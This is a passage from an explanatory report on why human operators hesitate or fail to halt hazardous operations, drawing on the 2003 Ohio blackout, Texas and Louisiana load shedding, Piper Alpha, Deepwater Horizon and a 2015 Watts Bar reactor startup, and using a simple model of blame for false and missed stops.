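The neighbours seem more to have preferred the less disruptive action. At 15:35, AEP's staff saw that a line they shared with FirstEnergy was overloaded, and asked PJM to arrange transmission loading relief, which reduces the power that companies send across a crowded line under sales contracts and normally takes 30 to 60 minutes to work. Most requests are for 25 to 50 MW, but AEP wanted 350 MW, and the operators were still checking why it needed so much when the line failed at 15:41. The relief would hardly have helped anyway, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers.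 Only load shedding by FirstEnergy could have reduced the flow enough, but FirstEnergy's operators had not noticed the danger, and AEP's staff could not cut off customers in Cleveland themselves.

### MISO's unclear authority

It was unclear whether MISO, the regional coordinator, could order FirstEnergy to shed load. The Task Force stated in one chapter that MISO's dispatchers had the authority and the responsibility to trip load. Elsewhere it found that MISO lacked the necessary authority because FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that bound MISO's members, but that MISO should have issued orders anyway. A MISO operator that afternoon would have had trouble telling which position was correct.

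NERC found that coordinators and utilities across the industry had different ideas of what their roles allowed and required. MISO had handed much of its supervision to the utilities it was supposed to supervise, so it did not independently check their work.

Clearer authority would probably not have prevented the blackout, because MISO could not fully see the problem either. Its operators did not learn that the first main line had failed until they reviewed the logs that evening. Their analysis software had been failing since early afternoon and did not give a usable result until 15:41. Firm authority to give orders might have mattered in the roughly 25 minutes that remained, if MISO's staff had understood what the software showed. But the Task Force attributed the lack of emergency action at MISO, PJM, AEP and FirstEnergy to not knowing or understanding enough about the state of the grid.

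### What the investigators wanted changed

In February 2004, NERC gave FirstEnergy until 30 June to be able to cut 1,500 MW of load in the Cleveland–Akron area within ten minutes of an order from MISO or its own system operator. The company could cut the load by hand, with automatic equipment, by lowering the voltage or by any other method that did not harm neighbouring grids. The requirement shortened the time needed to carry out a halt, and its ten-minute limit matches the time that was left when PJM called at 15:56.

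Other orders dealt with earlier parts of the delay. FirstEnergy had to repair its alarm software, run an automatic check of the grid's weak points every ten minutes and write down how its operators should recognise an emergency. NERC told every operator in the industry to spend at least five days a year on emergency training, with realistic simulations. MISO had to check that its agreements with utilities let it direct them in an emergency, including by ordering them to shed load.

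The Task Force also addressed fear of blame. Recommendation 8 asked legislators and regulators to protect operators, whether companies or individuals, from lawsuits when they shed load under approved guidelines, and to declare publicly that such a decision is not a sign of operator failure. The Task Force reasoned that operators "may hesitate" without assurances against lawsuits and other retaliation. Its concern was future emergencies, since it attributed the inaction in Ohio to a lack of understanding.

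The legal shield lowers the operator's threshold, F/(F + M), because it reduces F, the blame for a false stop, and leaves M unchanged. An operator who suspects danger should therefore act sooner. But the shield covers only load shedding that follows approved guidelines. FirstEnergy's plan concentrated on shortages, so an operator there who wanted to cut off customers to save an overloaded line might have wondered whether the guidelines applied. The shield also does not protect operators from angry customers or a disappointed employer, which is presumably why the Task Force wanted the public declaration as well.

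The Texas grid's current rule lets the operator on duty shed load without approval from above. This settles one of the questions left open between MISO and FirstEnergy, but it would not have helped anyone in Ohio notice that the alarms had stopped.

### Texas, February 2021

In the week of 14 February 2021, severe cold shut down power plants across Texas and neighbouring states. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) reports that an average of 34,000 MW of generation was out of service on ERCOT's grid for more than two days. That was nearly half of the highest winter demand ERCOT had ever recorded.

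ERCOT's operators ordered 20,000 MW of load shedding, the largest manual cut in US history, according to a statement quoted in American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. Grid operators in other states also ordered cuts, bringing the total to more than 23,400 MW. FERC and NERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) explains that the cuts were meant to keep entire systems from blacking out.

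If operators hesitated mainly because of the harm a halt causes, ERCOT's would have hesitated far more than FirstEnergy's, because they had to cut more than 13 times as much power, in freezing weather. The cut was about 29% of the load they could lose, taking ERCOT's record winter demand of 69,871 MW as the total, compared with 2.4% in Ohio.

The contrast fits the view that operators use their authority when they understand the danger, but cannot prove it, because the two cases differ in other ways. A shortage of generation is the emergency that utilities plan for, and operators can relieve it by cutting off customers almost anywhere. ERCOT was also the single control centre for its whole area, so its operators did not have to argue with a separate utility control room about who should give the order.

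The cuts lasted for days because load shedding could not replace the missing power. In Harris County, which includes Houston, it began at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February and ended just after midnight on 18 February, nearly 71 hours later. The *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2021), a federal log of grid emergencies, records a cut there of 4,966 MW, affecting 1.39 million customers. Across the state, more than 4.5 million people lost power. ERCOT had ordered rolling blackouts, which should move from one group of customers to the next, but some people went without electricity for as long as four days.

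More than 200 people died because of the storm, according to Fox Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities*. That figure covers the whole storm, so it does not show how many people would have lived if their power had stayed on. ERCOT's decision to shed load was only one cause of the long outages. Frozen power plants, and then failures in the gas supply, had left too little electricity for everyone, and the whole grid might have gone down without the cuts. Still, operators who order such cuts know that they are taking heating away from people in freezing weather, and if they hesitate, that may be the reason, rather than concern for their own careers.

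### Louisiana, May 2025

On the afternoon of Sunday 25 May 2025, MISO gave the kind of order it had not given in 2003. It told two Louisiana utilities, Entergy and Cleco, to cut about 600 MW of load (MISO announcement, quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation, 2025). Entergy cut off about 75,000 customers and Cleco about 25,000 (Audacy, 2025). In New Orleans, the power went off without warning just after 4:30 p.m., according to Big Easy Magazine's *Why Do Blackouts Keep Happening in New Orleans?* (2025).

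The emergency resembled Ohio's more than Texas's. MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025), a presentation to the state regulator, classed it as a transmission emergency rather than a regional shortage. Southern Louisiana could import only limited power, and a tornado had damaged one of the lines. Half of the area's own generation was unavailable, according to the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *May 25 Outage After Action Report* (2025), a consumer group's summary of the official reviews. MISO's managers believed that without the cut, failures might have spread from line to line.

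Entergy's staff were not convinced that the cut was necessary. Since 22 May, they had discussed with MISO another remedy, rerouting power by temporarily changing how the lines connected. Entergy Louisiana's *May 25 Load Shed Event* (2025) describes how the company's operators asked MISO about this plan before and after the order to shed load. Their models showed no need for a cut if MISO used the plan. But a separate Entergy company, which handles dealings with MISO, carried out the order, as Entergy Louisiana (2025) confirmed.

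It is hard to say whether this was a false stop. If Entergy's models were right, a less disruptive remedy was available and 100,000 customers lost power unnecessarily, but if MISO was right, the cut prevented a much larger blackout. Both relied on models, and each knew the grid differently. Entergy obeyed while it still disagreed, which matters more to the question of authority. A clear chain of command had removed the uncertainty of 2003 about who could give the order, but it had not produced a shared understanding of why the order was necessary.

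The reaction shows the kind of blame people face when they shed load. The day after the cut, Entergy said in a public statement that it was still trying "to understand their directive". Entergy's *A message to customers in South Louisiana* said the company was "deeply disappointed", noted that MISO had ordered the outage and conceded that its execution had been unsatisfactory. The Center Square's *MISO addresses New Orleans outage, defends decision* reported that MISO's executives had to defend themselves before the New Orleans City Council, where they called the cut a last resort. Two decades after Recommendation 8, officials and customers still treated load shedding as a failure that someone had to answer for. However, the criticism fell mainly on the two organisations, and an individual operator at MISO may have felt little of it.

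### Texas Senate Bill 6

Operators may find it easier to shed load if they can start with customers who would suffer less. Texas has begun to prepare for this as data centres and other very large users join its grid. Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, requires the Public Utility Commission to set standards for connecting any site that will use more than 75 MW. *Public Utility Commission Of Texas Issues Proposed Rules For Large Load Interconnections* (Blumrosen, 2026) lists the disclosure of backup generation among the requirements. A site with its own generators may be able to leave the grid in an emergency and keep working.

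The commission first applied the idea in July 2026, when it approved an AI data centre beside a wind farm on condition that the site cut its power use rapidly during grid emergencies. The order also limits the site's part in demand response programmes, under which customers agree to use less power when supply is short. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, suggests that the order could become a template for other large users.

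Cutting power to large sites first could affect far fewer people. Disconnecting twenty 75 MW sites would shed the 1,500 MW that FirstEnergy needed to cut. At Harris County's 2021 ratio of customers to megawatts, the same cut would otherwise take power from about 420,000 customers. An unnecessary halt would do less harm, so operators would need less evidence to order one. To relieve an overloaded line, however, the sites would have to be in the right part of the grid, and the operator would still have to recognise that the line was in trouble.

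Before adopting its general rules for connecting large users, the commission dropped a proposed non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt of contracted demand and gave developers more time to start drawing power. It had adopted the rules by 21 September 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

Data centres can also cause trouble by disconnecting without an order. Their protective equipment may switch them off the grid when the voltage dips, and if several large sites disconnect at once, the sudden drop in demand can upset the balance between generation and use. In Ohio in 2003, falling voltage similarly led large industrial customers' equipment to go offline automatically. *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026) reports that the Texas commission voted unanimously on 9 July 2026 for rules meant to prevent cascading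 outages. *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026) calls them "ride-through" rules, because they concern whether a site stays connected through a brief disturbance. Texas therefore wants data centres to disconnect quickly when an operator orders it, but to stay connected through disturbances that would otherwise trigger their protective equipment.

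## Accident reports from offshore oil: Piper Alpha to Deepwater Horizon

When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in the North Sea on the night of 6 July 1988, the managers of two neighbouring platforms heard about it within about twenty minutes. Their pipelines ran to the burning platform, so they had to decide whether to stop production. One of the two platforms, Claymore, continued production for an hour. The disaster killed 165 of the 226 people on Piper Alpha and two rescuers.

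The public inquiry into Piper Alpha, led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen, published its report in 1990. *Rammebetingelser som bakenforliggende faktorer for ulykker*, a study of the conditions that lead to accidents by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, uses Cullen's report to reconstruct the night on Claymore. The study records what the managers knew and when, which helps distinguish reluctance from misunderstanding.

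### The installation manager and the pipelines

An offshore installation manager runs a platform from day to day and takes command in an emergency. *Selecting Managers for a Hazardous Environment*, an interview study of 38 oil and gas companies in the UK, found that employers wanted managers who were decisive, communicated well and had a stable disposition. The companies chose managers mainly on past performance, appraisals and other managers' recommendations, and relied less on formal tests. A good record in normal operations may be a poor guide to how someone will behave when a neighbouring platform is on fire.

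Piper Alpha was the hub of a pipeline network. Its oil went through a pipeline to a terminal in Orkney. Oil from the Claymore platform joined that line on the way, and oil from a third platform, Tartan, travelled through Claymore. Three gas lines connected Piper Alpha to Claymore, Tartan and a pumping station called MCP-01. Occidental Petroleum operated Piper Alpha and Claymore, and Texaco operated Tartan.

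Claymore's pumping could feed the fire, because pressure in the shared oil line could push oil back towards Piper Alpha and out through any broken pipe. Stopping the pumps would have removed that pressure. The gas lines also fed the fire, but they already held a large amount of gas under high pressure, which would have stayed there after the other platforms stopped adding more. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of Cullen's report, emptying these lines would have taken several days.

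Each gas line came up from the seabed to Piper Alpha through a vertical pipe called a riser. The platform had emergency valves, but the part of the riser before the valve had no protection from fire. If that part burst, closing the valve on Piper Alpha would not stop the gas from escaping.

### The pump that looked ready

The first missed chance to stop that evening was on Piper Alpha itself. At about 21:45, one of two pumps for condensate (a mixture of light liquid hydrocarbons) failed. The night shift decided to start the other pump, which the day shift had taken out of service for maintenance. Workers had also removed its relief valve that day and covered the opening with a plate that was not leak-tight. When the night shift started the pump, condensate escaped and, at about 22:00, exploded.

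The night shift knew about the work on the pump but not about the missing valve. The two jobs had separate permits that did not mention each other. Permits for suspended jobs were kept in the safety office, sorted by trade rather than location, so a supervisor could not easily check what was out of service in a given area. The plate was also hard to see from the pump.

The crew had reason to hurry, because without a working pump they would have had to cut back the platform's gas processing. But there is no sign that anyone started the pump despite suspecting it was dangerous. A stronger right to refuse the restart would have been little use to people who thought the pump was safe.

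Earlier that year, a senior maintenance technician had raised concerns about the permit system at a meeting at company headquarters, but the system did not improve. *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018), the National Academies' record of a workshop on offshore safety, includes an account by Steve Rae, an electrician who survived the fire. He said that the platform usually shut down for three to six weeks in summer while workers tested its safety valves. In 1988, according to Rae, Occidental kept it running because demand and income were too high. If he is right, managers had already refused to stop production for safety tests weeks before anyone worked on the pump.

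After the explosion, a control room operator shut down Piper Alpha's own production by pressing the emergency stop before he escaped. The blast had wrecked the room, so he needed no time to interpret the signs.

### An hour on Claymore

Claymore's installation manager, S. B. Sandlin, had written authority to stop production on his own initiative. His operations superintendent, Davidson, pressed him to use it. Davidson's best source of information was the Tharos, a firefighting and rescue vessel about 550 metres from Piper Alpha.

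| Time | What Claymore's managers learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 22:00 | Piper Alpha has sent a mayday after an explosion and fire | Both try to phone Piper Alpha and fail |
| After a second mayday, sent between 22:04 and 22:08 | Radio traffic is heavy and confusing | Sandlin sends Claymore's standby vessel and calls his superior onshore, Bryce |
| About 22:15 | The Tharos reports fire and thick black smoke | Davidson wants to shut the main oil line, but Sandlin continues because its pressure is steady |
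| 22:20 | Claymore's telephones fail | Davidson raises a shutdown again while Sandlin tries to reach Occidental's emergency centre |
| 22:30 | The fire is spreading and people are in the sea | Davidson asks again, but Sandlin expects Piper Alpha's fire pumps to control the fire |
| 22:50–22:55 | A huge explosion has engulfed Piper Alpha | Sandlin is on a satellite link to Bryce and then to Bryce's superior, MacAllan, who orders a shutdown |
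| About 23:00 | | Claymore begins a gradual shutdown |
| About 23:10 | | Oil production has stopped |

Davidson feared that heat would break the oil line on Piper Alpha and release oil into the fire. The steady pressure did not rule this out, because a line can hold its pressure until it breaks. Sandlin was also wrong to trust the fire pumps. Piper Alpha's crew had switched the diesel pumps to manual because divers were in the water, and after the explosion nobody could reach the pumps to start them.

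After MacAllan gave the order, the halt took another ten minutes because the managers chose a gradual shutdown to protect Claymore's compressors. An emergency shutdown would have worked immediately.

### Tartan waited too

Tartan took longer. According to SINTEF, it began to stop production between 22:55 and 23:23, and closed its main export valve at 23:52. The Center for Chemical Process Safety gives a shorter delay of 30 to 60 minutes for the neighbouring platforms. The figures may differ partly because Tartan seems to have closed its gas line to Piper Alpha at about 22:30, well before it stopped the flow of oil.

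The Center reports that managers on the other platforms knew there was a problem but not how serious it was, and assumed that someone would tell them if they needed to stop. Tartan's manager worked for a different company than the people who could best describe the danger. MacAllan told Sandlin to radio Tartan and get it to shut down, and contacted Texaco himself to stress that its gas line had to be depressurised quickly. As in Ohio, the people who wanted the halt had no power to shut down the other company's equipment.

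### What the delay changed

According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, a journal about industrial accidents, Tartan's gas line burst at 22:20, the line to MCP-01 at 22:50 and Claymore's at 23:20. Gas initially escaped from the Tartan line at about three tonnes a second. The 22:50 explosion destroyed a rescue boat, killing two of its three crew and six men they had just pulled from the sea.

Cullen thought the Tartan riser would probably have lasted longer if the other platforms had stopped producing oil before 22:20, because burning oil was heating it. He was less sure that stopping later would have helped, since by then Tartan's gas was also burning. Stopping would therefore have been most valuable in the first twenty minutes.

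For much of that time, Claymore's managers had little information. Davidson first proposed a shutdown at about 22:15. If Sandlin had agreed at once and chosen a gradual shutdown, it would have finished at about 22:25, five minutes after the riser burst. Only an emergency shutdown could have stopped Claymore's oil in time, and Tartan would have had to act as well.

Rae told the workshop that the fire might have burnt itself out without the oil and gas from Claymore and Tartan. That may be true of the oil fire, but *Process Safety*, an article from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the contents of the three high-pressure pipelines. The other platforms could not have removed that gas in an hour. Their delay probably made the fire worsen sooner, but it is much harder to say how many of the dead would have lived if the platforms had stopped production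 promptly.

More time would have helped the people still on board. Many had gathered in the living quarters, as their training required, to wait for evacuation. No order to leave came, and 81 people died there from smoke. Rae said the men who survived had ignored the procedure and found their own way to the water.

### Did Sandlin hesitate or misunderstand?

Cullen concluded that Sandlin did not want to take responsibility for stopping production, and that he stopped it as a direct result of MacAllan's instructions. Sandlin denied this. He testified that he had deliberately not consulted anyone, because the decision was his, and that he had called the shore to exchange information. He said he decided to shut down when Davidson shouted through the radio room that Piper Alpha was much worse.

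The timing cannot show whether Sandlin was waiting for permission or for better evidence, because he learned of the huge explosion and received MacAllan's order within the same few minutes. Davidson thought at the time that Sandlin was asking MacAllan for instructions and advice, which supports Cullen's view.

Davidson's own conduct is better evidence, because he had much the same information as Sandlin and wanted to stop about forty minutes earlier. Either he thought the danger more likely or he needed less evidence to act. They certainly disagreed partly about the facts, since Sandlin trusted the pressure readings and the fire pumps. But Davidson could also recommend a halt without having to answer for the lost production, as Sandlin would.

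A rough calculation, leaving out the lives at risk, suggests that stopping was the right choice for the company by then. Rae said Piper Alpha's output was worth $5 million a day at its 1979 peak. If an unnecessary stop had cost Claymore a full day of output worth that much, it would still have been small beside the insurance claims of about $1.4 billion that followed the disaster. On those figures, a stop was worthwhile if it had more than a 1 in 280 chance of preventing the loss. If half the loss was already unavoidable at 22:15, the chance had to be more than 1 in 140.

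Claymore kept producing for seventy minutes after the first mayday. Reluctance can explain at most the forty minutes between Davidson's first request and MacAllan's order, and misunderstanding must account for part of that time. The evidence of reluctance is still stronger than in Ohio, where nobody in the control room appears to have proposed a halt.

Cullen's finding does not explain why Sandlin avoided the responsibility. SINTEF looked for a specific discussion of incentives in Cullen's report and could not find one. Sandlin may have feared blame for an unnecessary shutdown, but he may also have thought that someone with a wider view should make a decision affecting several platforms.

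### A right that depended on a phone call

Under Occidental's emergency manual, Sandlin could stop Claymore on his own initiative, but he had good reason to expect a call first. The platform in trouble was supposed to start the shutdown of itself or of the whole system. Since no platform could automatically shut down another's equipment, its staff had to tell the others what was happening and what to do. This procedure depended on the control rooms being able to talk to each other, and the first explosion on 6 July had destroyed Piper Alpha's control room.

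Sandlin said he would have shut down Claymore if someone on Piper Alpha had asked him to. Piper Alpha's manager had not asked Claymore to shut down during a serious incident in 1984, and SINTEF lists this experience among the influences on Sandlin's decision to keep Claymore running. He may have taken the lack of a request in 1988 as a sign that Piper Alpha's crew could cope.

Silence from a platform is reassuring only if the platform is able to call. Suppose a platform with working telephones would call nine times out of ten when it needed its neighbours to stop, and never otherwise. Silence would then cut the odds that a stop was needed to a tenth of what they had been. If an explosion has destroyed the telephones, the neighbours will hear nothing whether or not a stop is needed, so the odds stay the same. Sandlin and Davidson had both tried and failed to phone Piper Alpha, so they had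 some reason to discount the silence.

Reaching someone onshore also took time. After Claymore's telephones failed at 22:20, Sandlin spent several minutes getting through by satellite. Witnesses disagreed about whether he succeeded at 22:38 or later. Occidental's telecommunications manager knew that damage to Piper Alpha could cut off the other platforms' telephones, but Davidson and MacAllan did not.

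Reaching a superior did not guarantee a decision either. Bryce gave no order to stop when Sandlin first called, over a poor radio connection. He gave none when they spoke again about forty minutes later, by which time both knew the situation was serious. A manager hoping for guidance could easily take the lack of an order as approval to continue.

Davidson may have had the authority to shut down production, since Sandlin said his own subordinates could also have done so. If Davidson knew this, he still chose to ask three times and then shout to Sandlin to put the question to MacAllan. Stopping Claymore himself would have meant openly overruling the manager in the middle of an emergency. People can find it hard to use their authority to halt when a superior in the same room has just decided to carry on.

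### What Cullen recommended and what the law changed

Cullen made 106 recommendations, two of which relate directly to Claymore. Recommendation 71 would require companies to review their pipeline emergency procedures regularly, checking that the manuals were correct, that the people who had to carry them out agreed with them, and that they matched the procedures on connected platforms. Recommendation 72 would require a procedure for shutting down one platform when continued production there could worsen an emergency on another.

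Under Recommendation 72, a manager who stops production is following a procedure agreed in advance, so a false stop is easier to defend. This lowers F, the blame for a false stop in the earlier calculation. The manager also no longer has to wait for a call from a control room that may not exist. But someone must still judge whether continued production could make things worse, and Sandlin and Davidson disagreed about that.

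The companies had not prepared their platform managers for a disaster that disabled a neighbouring platform. Cullen also believed that regular exercises for a fire or explosion on one of the three platforms would have avoided many of the misunderstandings, delays and hesitations on Claymore and Tartan. SINTEF considers this lack of training central to what happened. Rehearsing the shutdown could help under either explanation, because it teaches managers what the signs mean and that the company expects them to act.

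The energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented Cullen's report to Parliament on 12 November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that Wakeham's department would lose responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, which already regulated large industrial plants on land. The change separated the regulation of safety from the promotion of production. Inspectors from the energy department had visited Piper Alpha the month before the fire, but their superficial inspection missed obvious faults.

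New regulations in 1992 required every installation to have a safety case, a document in which the company analyses the platform's risks and shows that it can operate safely. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*, an installation had to shut down if the Executive did not approve its safety case. For long-standing hazards, the company must therefore justify running the platform, whereas previously somebody had to justify stopping it. The people on duty must still decide whether to shut down when a fire suddenly breaks out on a neighbouring platform.

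### Accidents in which the work looked safe

Two later accidents resemble the pump restart on Piper Alpha more than the delay on Claymore. One was onshore, at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. Operators starting up a unit overfilled a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates oil into lighter and heavier parts, causing an explosion. According to SINTEF, they did not realise that they were overfilling the column or that doing so could cause a major accident.

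The operators routinely filled the column higher than the written procedure allowed, for a reason that seemed sensible. They worried that it might run dry and damage the equipment. The column's instruments were poor, and the operators had too little training to know where the danger began. To get them to stop sooner, a manager would have needed to give them a reliable level reading and explain why a high level was dangerous.

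SINTEF uses the case to distinguish taking a risk, which means weighing the options and knowingly choosing a dangerous one, from running a risk, which means choosing an action without seeing what it could lead to. It cites Wagenaar and Groeneweg's 1987 study of accidents at sea, which found that the people making decisions on board seldom took risks knowingly, and that many accidents came from risks they did not see. If this holds for oil and gas, a stop-work policy will prevent only a minority of missed stops, because most people who carry on will not see any danger.

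The second accident was the blowout of the Montara well off Australia on 21 August 2009. That March, the crew had tried to seal the bottom of the well's steel lining with cement, but some of the cement flowed back, probably because a valve had failed. The crew reported this to shore, and staff there said to pump the cement down again and close the well until it set. Pumping cement back down is poor practice because it can contaminate the cement.

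The crew had noticed something odd and asked for advice, but were told the work could continue. Nobody properly tested the seal afterwards. The inquiry found that staff on the rig and onshore had overlooked signs of a bad seal in the job reports. Some of the operating company's staff also wrongly believed that the seawater in the well would hold back the oil and gas.

The crew reacted quickly once the danger was obvious. A few hours before the blowout, oil or gas pushed up into the well, and the crew prepared to evacuate while they tried to plug it. They could not set the plug in time, but all 69 people got off safely. The well leaked for 74 days.

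The chance to prevent the Montara accident came months before the blowout, when the cement flowed back. Being free to stop without permission would have helped only if someone had doubted the instruction from shore, but the inquiry's findings suggest that the people involved thought the well was sound.

### Deepwater Horizon

Eight months later, on 20 April 2010, a well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The accident killed 11 of the 126 people on board, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Lillian Espinoza-Gala, who had worked offshore and later joined an independent study group on the disaster, described it at the same workshop as Rae. According to the National Academies record, she said that people misread the well and that communication was poor among crew members from different companies and between the rig and its managers onshore.

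If the crew misread the well, the accident would be more like Montara than Claymore. Poor communication makes it harder to distinguish misunderstanding from reluctance to act, because a worker may have doubts that never reach the person in charge. Investigators would then find that the person in charge had misunderstood the danger, even though someone else had seen part of it and been reluctant to speak.

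Espinoza-Gala also described pressure to save money. BP's chief executive had ordered a 22% cut in operating budgets under a programme called "Every Dollar Counts". She argued that managers feel this pressure from investors, while the people on the rig suffer most from the shortcuts. Such pressure could have made a halt less welcome, but it could also have left people less time to investigate an odd reading before anyone considered a halt.

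The Deepwater Horizon's crew had already seen how expensive an interruption could be. In May 2008, the rig almost sank after a mechanic failed to record that work on a ballast valve was unfinished. Two crew members swam underwater to close the valve, and repairs stopped drilling for 96 hours. Like the night shift on Piper Alpha, the crew had been unaware of a job that the paperwork did not show. According to Espinoza-Gala, nobody reported the near miss, so other crews could not learn from it.

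In 2012, prosecutors charged two BP well site leaders who had been on the rig, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, with 22 counts of manslaughter over the 11 deaths in the blowout, and with a pollution offence. The Department of Justice dropped the manslaughter charges in December 2015. Vidrine pleaded guilty to the pollution charge and paid a $50,000 fine, and a jury acquitted Kaluza of it.

The threat of prison greatly increases M, the blame for a missed stop. In the invented example from the theory of blame, raising M from three units to thirty while F stays at one would lower the operator's threshold from 25% to about 3%. Someone who suspects a blowout should then stop much sooner. But the threat cannot help someone who has misread the well and sees no danger. It may also encourage people to refer difficult decisions to someone onshore to avoid facing the charge alone.

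### Would the US stop-work clauses have helped?

In 2013, US regulators added the clauses on stop-work authority and ultimate work authority to the offshore safety rules. On a platform like Claymore, the stop-work clause would give a superintendent in Davidson's position a clear right to stop without the manager's agreement. He might still have to argue that it applied, because the immediate danger was to people on another platform. He would also have to use it against his own manager's decision, and Davidson apparently did not use the power that Sandlin said Davidson had.

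The clause on ultimate work authority would not have put Claymore and Tartan under one manager, since they were separate platforms with different operators. Cullen's Recommendation 72 fits that problem better, because it calls for a plan to shut down each platform in an emergency on the other.

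## Inspection records from nuclear control rooms

Accident reports cover only the failures to stop that ended in harm. American nuclear inspectors also investigate cases in which a crew carried on despite its doubts and no harm followed. In November 2015, a shift manager at the Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee went ahead with a step in a reactor startup that his operators had advised against. Nobody was harmed, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission spent more than five years investigating the decision and arguing about it with the plant's owner.

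### What a trip does and what it costs

A trip inserts the control rods into the reactor core, where they absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel, so the crew must keep cooling it.

After a scram, or reactor trip, the plant sells no electricity until the reactor restarts. A 1,000 MW reactor generates 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, so at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, each day offline costs almost $1 million in sales. Rapid changes in temperature and pressure also add to the wear on pipes and valves, and the NRC counts unplanned scrams when it rates a plant's performance. The NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a textbook for the agency's inspectors, explains that a trip can set off so many alarms that operators suspend their usual formal response until they can keep up.

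The protection system trips the reactor when a reading such as pressure crosses a fixed limit. Designers leave a margin between normal readings and the limit so that harmless fluctuations don't cause false stops. A reading inside that margin can be abnormal without triggering anything, so somebody has to decide what to do about it.

Plants leave this decision to a group when a fault develops slowly. Operators and engineers assess the faulty equipment, set extra limits that require the crew to act before the official threshold is reached, and ask a manager to approve the plan. A fault that develops within an hour leaves no time for this, so the crew on shift must judge it alone.

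### The operator's legal authority

Each plant has a conduct-of-operations procedure, the rulebook for its control room. According to the NRC manual, a typical procedure requires operators to trip the reactor by hand, without asking permission, whenever the reactor's safety is in jeopardy. Operators may also start a safety system that failed to start automatically, or take over from a faulty automatic controller when time is short.

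The rules are much stricter for routine changes to the reactor's power. A supervisor must approve the change, a second licensed operator should check it, and a senior operator must watch. As with stopping and restarting work offshore, an operator needs less permission to make the plant safer than to raise its power.

The plant's licence requires written procedures for operating the reactor, and an NRC quality regulation, Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, requires staff to follow them. An instruction in a company's own procedure can therefore become a legal duty. The emergency clause described earlier, 10 CFR 50.54(x), covers actions that the licence would otherwise forbid. A senior operator who uses it does not need the NRC's approval first, but must report the action within an hour. The licence already allows an ordinary trip, so operators do not normally need the clause for one.

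The shift manager is the most senior manager on shift and has overall responsibility for safe operation. A control room supervisor can order people away from the controls if they distract the crew. These rules do not protect operators from pressure that comes from another office.

### What the doctrine tells an unsure operator to do

Under the industry's rule of conservative decision-making, operators who are in doubt should put the plant in a known safe state and accept the lost production. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies set up after Three Mile Island, issued principles for operational decision-making in December 2001. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) built on them. INPO wanted operators to have the authority to make the plant safe when conditions were unexpected or uncertain, to know that their managers expected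 them to use it, and to have senior leaders' support when they did.

INPO traced the need for these principles to Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and the 2002 discovery of damage to the reactor vessel's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In its view, problems at such plants had built up over time, often because of the organisation's culture, and staff could have prevented the events or made them less severe by recognising the problems sooner.

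In most of the accidents described so far, people who did not understand the danger carried on. Under the doctrine, an operator who cannot explain a reading has a reason to stop, without having to show that it means danger. But this helps only operators who know they are confused. In the Ohio control room, such a rule might have influenced the operator who realised at 15:42 that something was seriously wrong with the computers, but it would not have helped an hour earlier.

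The doctrine also needs a state that everyone knows to be safe, and a sensible idea of how much doubt is enough to stop. INPO wanted staff not to "proceed in the face of uncertainty", but no operation is completely certain, so a crew that followed this literally would never start a reactor. INPO also asked staff to distinguish choices that the rules allow from choices that are prudent. Staff must therefore judge how much doubt is acceptable, and a manager with a schedule to keep may judge differently from an operator.

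INPO believed that safety, production and cost control support one another in the long run, but recognised that production goals could give staff mixed signals. It wanted rewards and sanctions to match the safety policy. In the earlier formula, this means lowering F, the blame for a false stop, and raising M, the blame for a missed one. Halving F and doubling M in the invented example would lower the operator's threshold from 25% to about 8%.

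### The startup at Watts Bar

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a utility owned by the US government, runs the Watts Bar nuclear plant. On the night of 10–11 November 2015, the crew was restarting Unit 1 after maintenance. The reactor was not yet producing power, so a trip would have been no use, and the relevant halt was a pause in the startup.

The crew was about to heat the water in the reactor's cooling system. Water expands as it warms, so operators have to keep draining some. They watch its level in the pressurizer, a tank in which a cushion of steam keeps the pressure steady. If water fills the tank, the cushion disappears and a little more heating can raise the pressure sharply.

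Watts Bar had three ways to drain the water. The normal one was out of service for a valve repair that was running late. Another ran through the system that removes leftover heat from a reactor after shutdown, but the next stage of the startup required the crew to put that system on standby, which would leave only a backup called excess letdown. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Report No. 2-2016-042 and Apparent Violations* (2020) describes how the operators raised concerns about relying on the backup. Staff at the plant's outage control centre, which ran the maintenance schedule, discussed these concerns with them but urged them to keep to the schedule. The shift manager told the crew to continue.

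The backup could not hold the level in the pressurizer steady, and over the next 80 minutes it rose from about 45% to 79%, according to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty*. The operators then reopened the drain they had closed and brought the level down before it reached the high-level alarm. If the level had kept rising at the same average rate, the gauge would have reached 100% about 50 minutes later.

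Workers finished the valve repair later the same day, and the startup continued normally. Waiting for the repair would therefore have delayed the startup by less than a day.

A limit agreed in advance could have shortened the 80 minutes. The NRC's manual recommends that crews discuss "abort criteria", the conditions for abandoning a job, before they begin it. If the Watts Bar crew had agreed to reopen the drain once the level passed 55%, they would have reached that limit after about 24 minutes at the average rate of rise. But the crew had no approved procedure for an uncontrolled rise. They also did not start the drain's pump before reopening the drain, although the written procedure required it.

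### Why the shift manager did not stop

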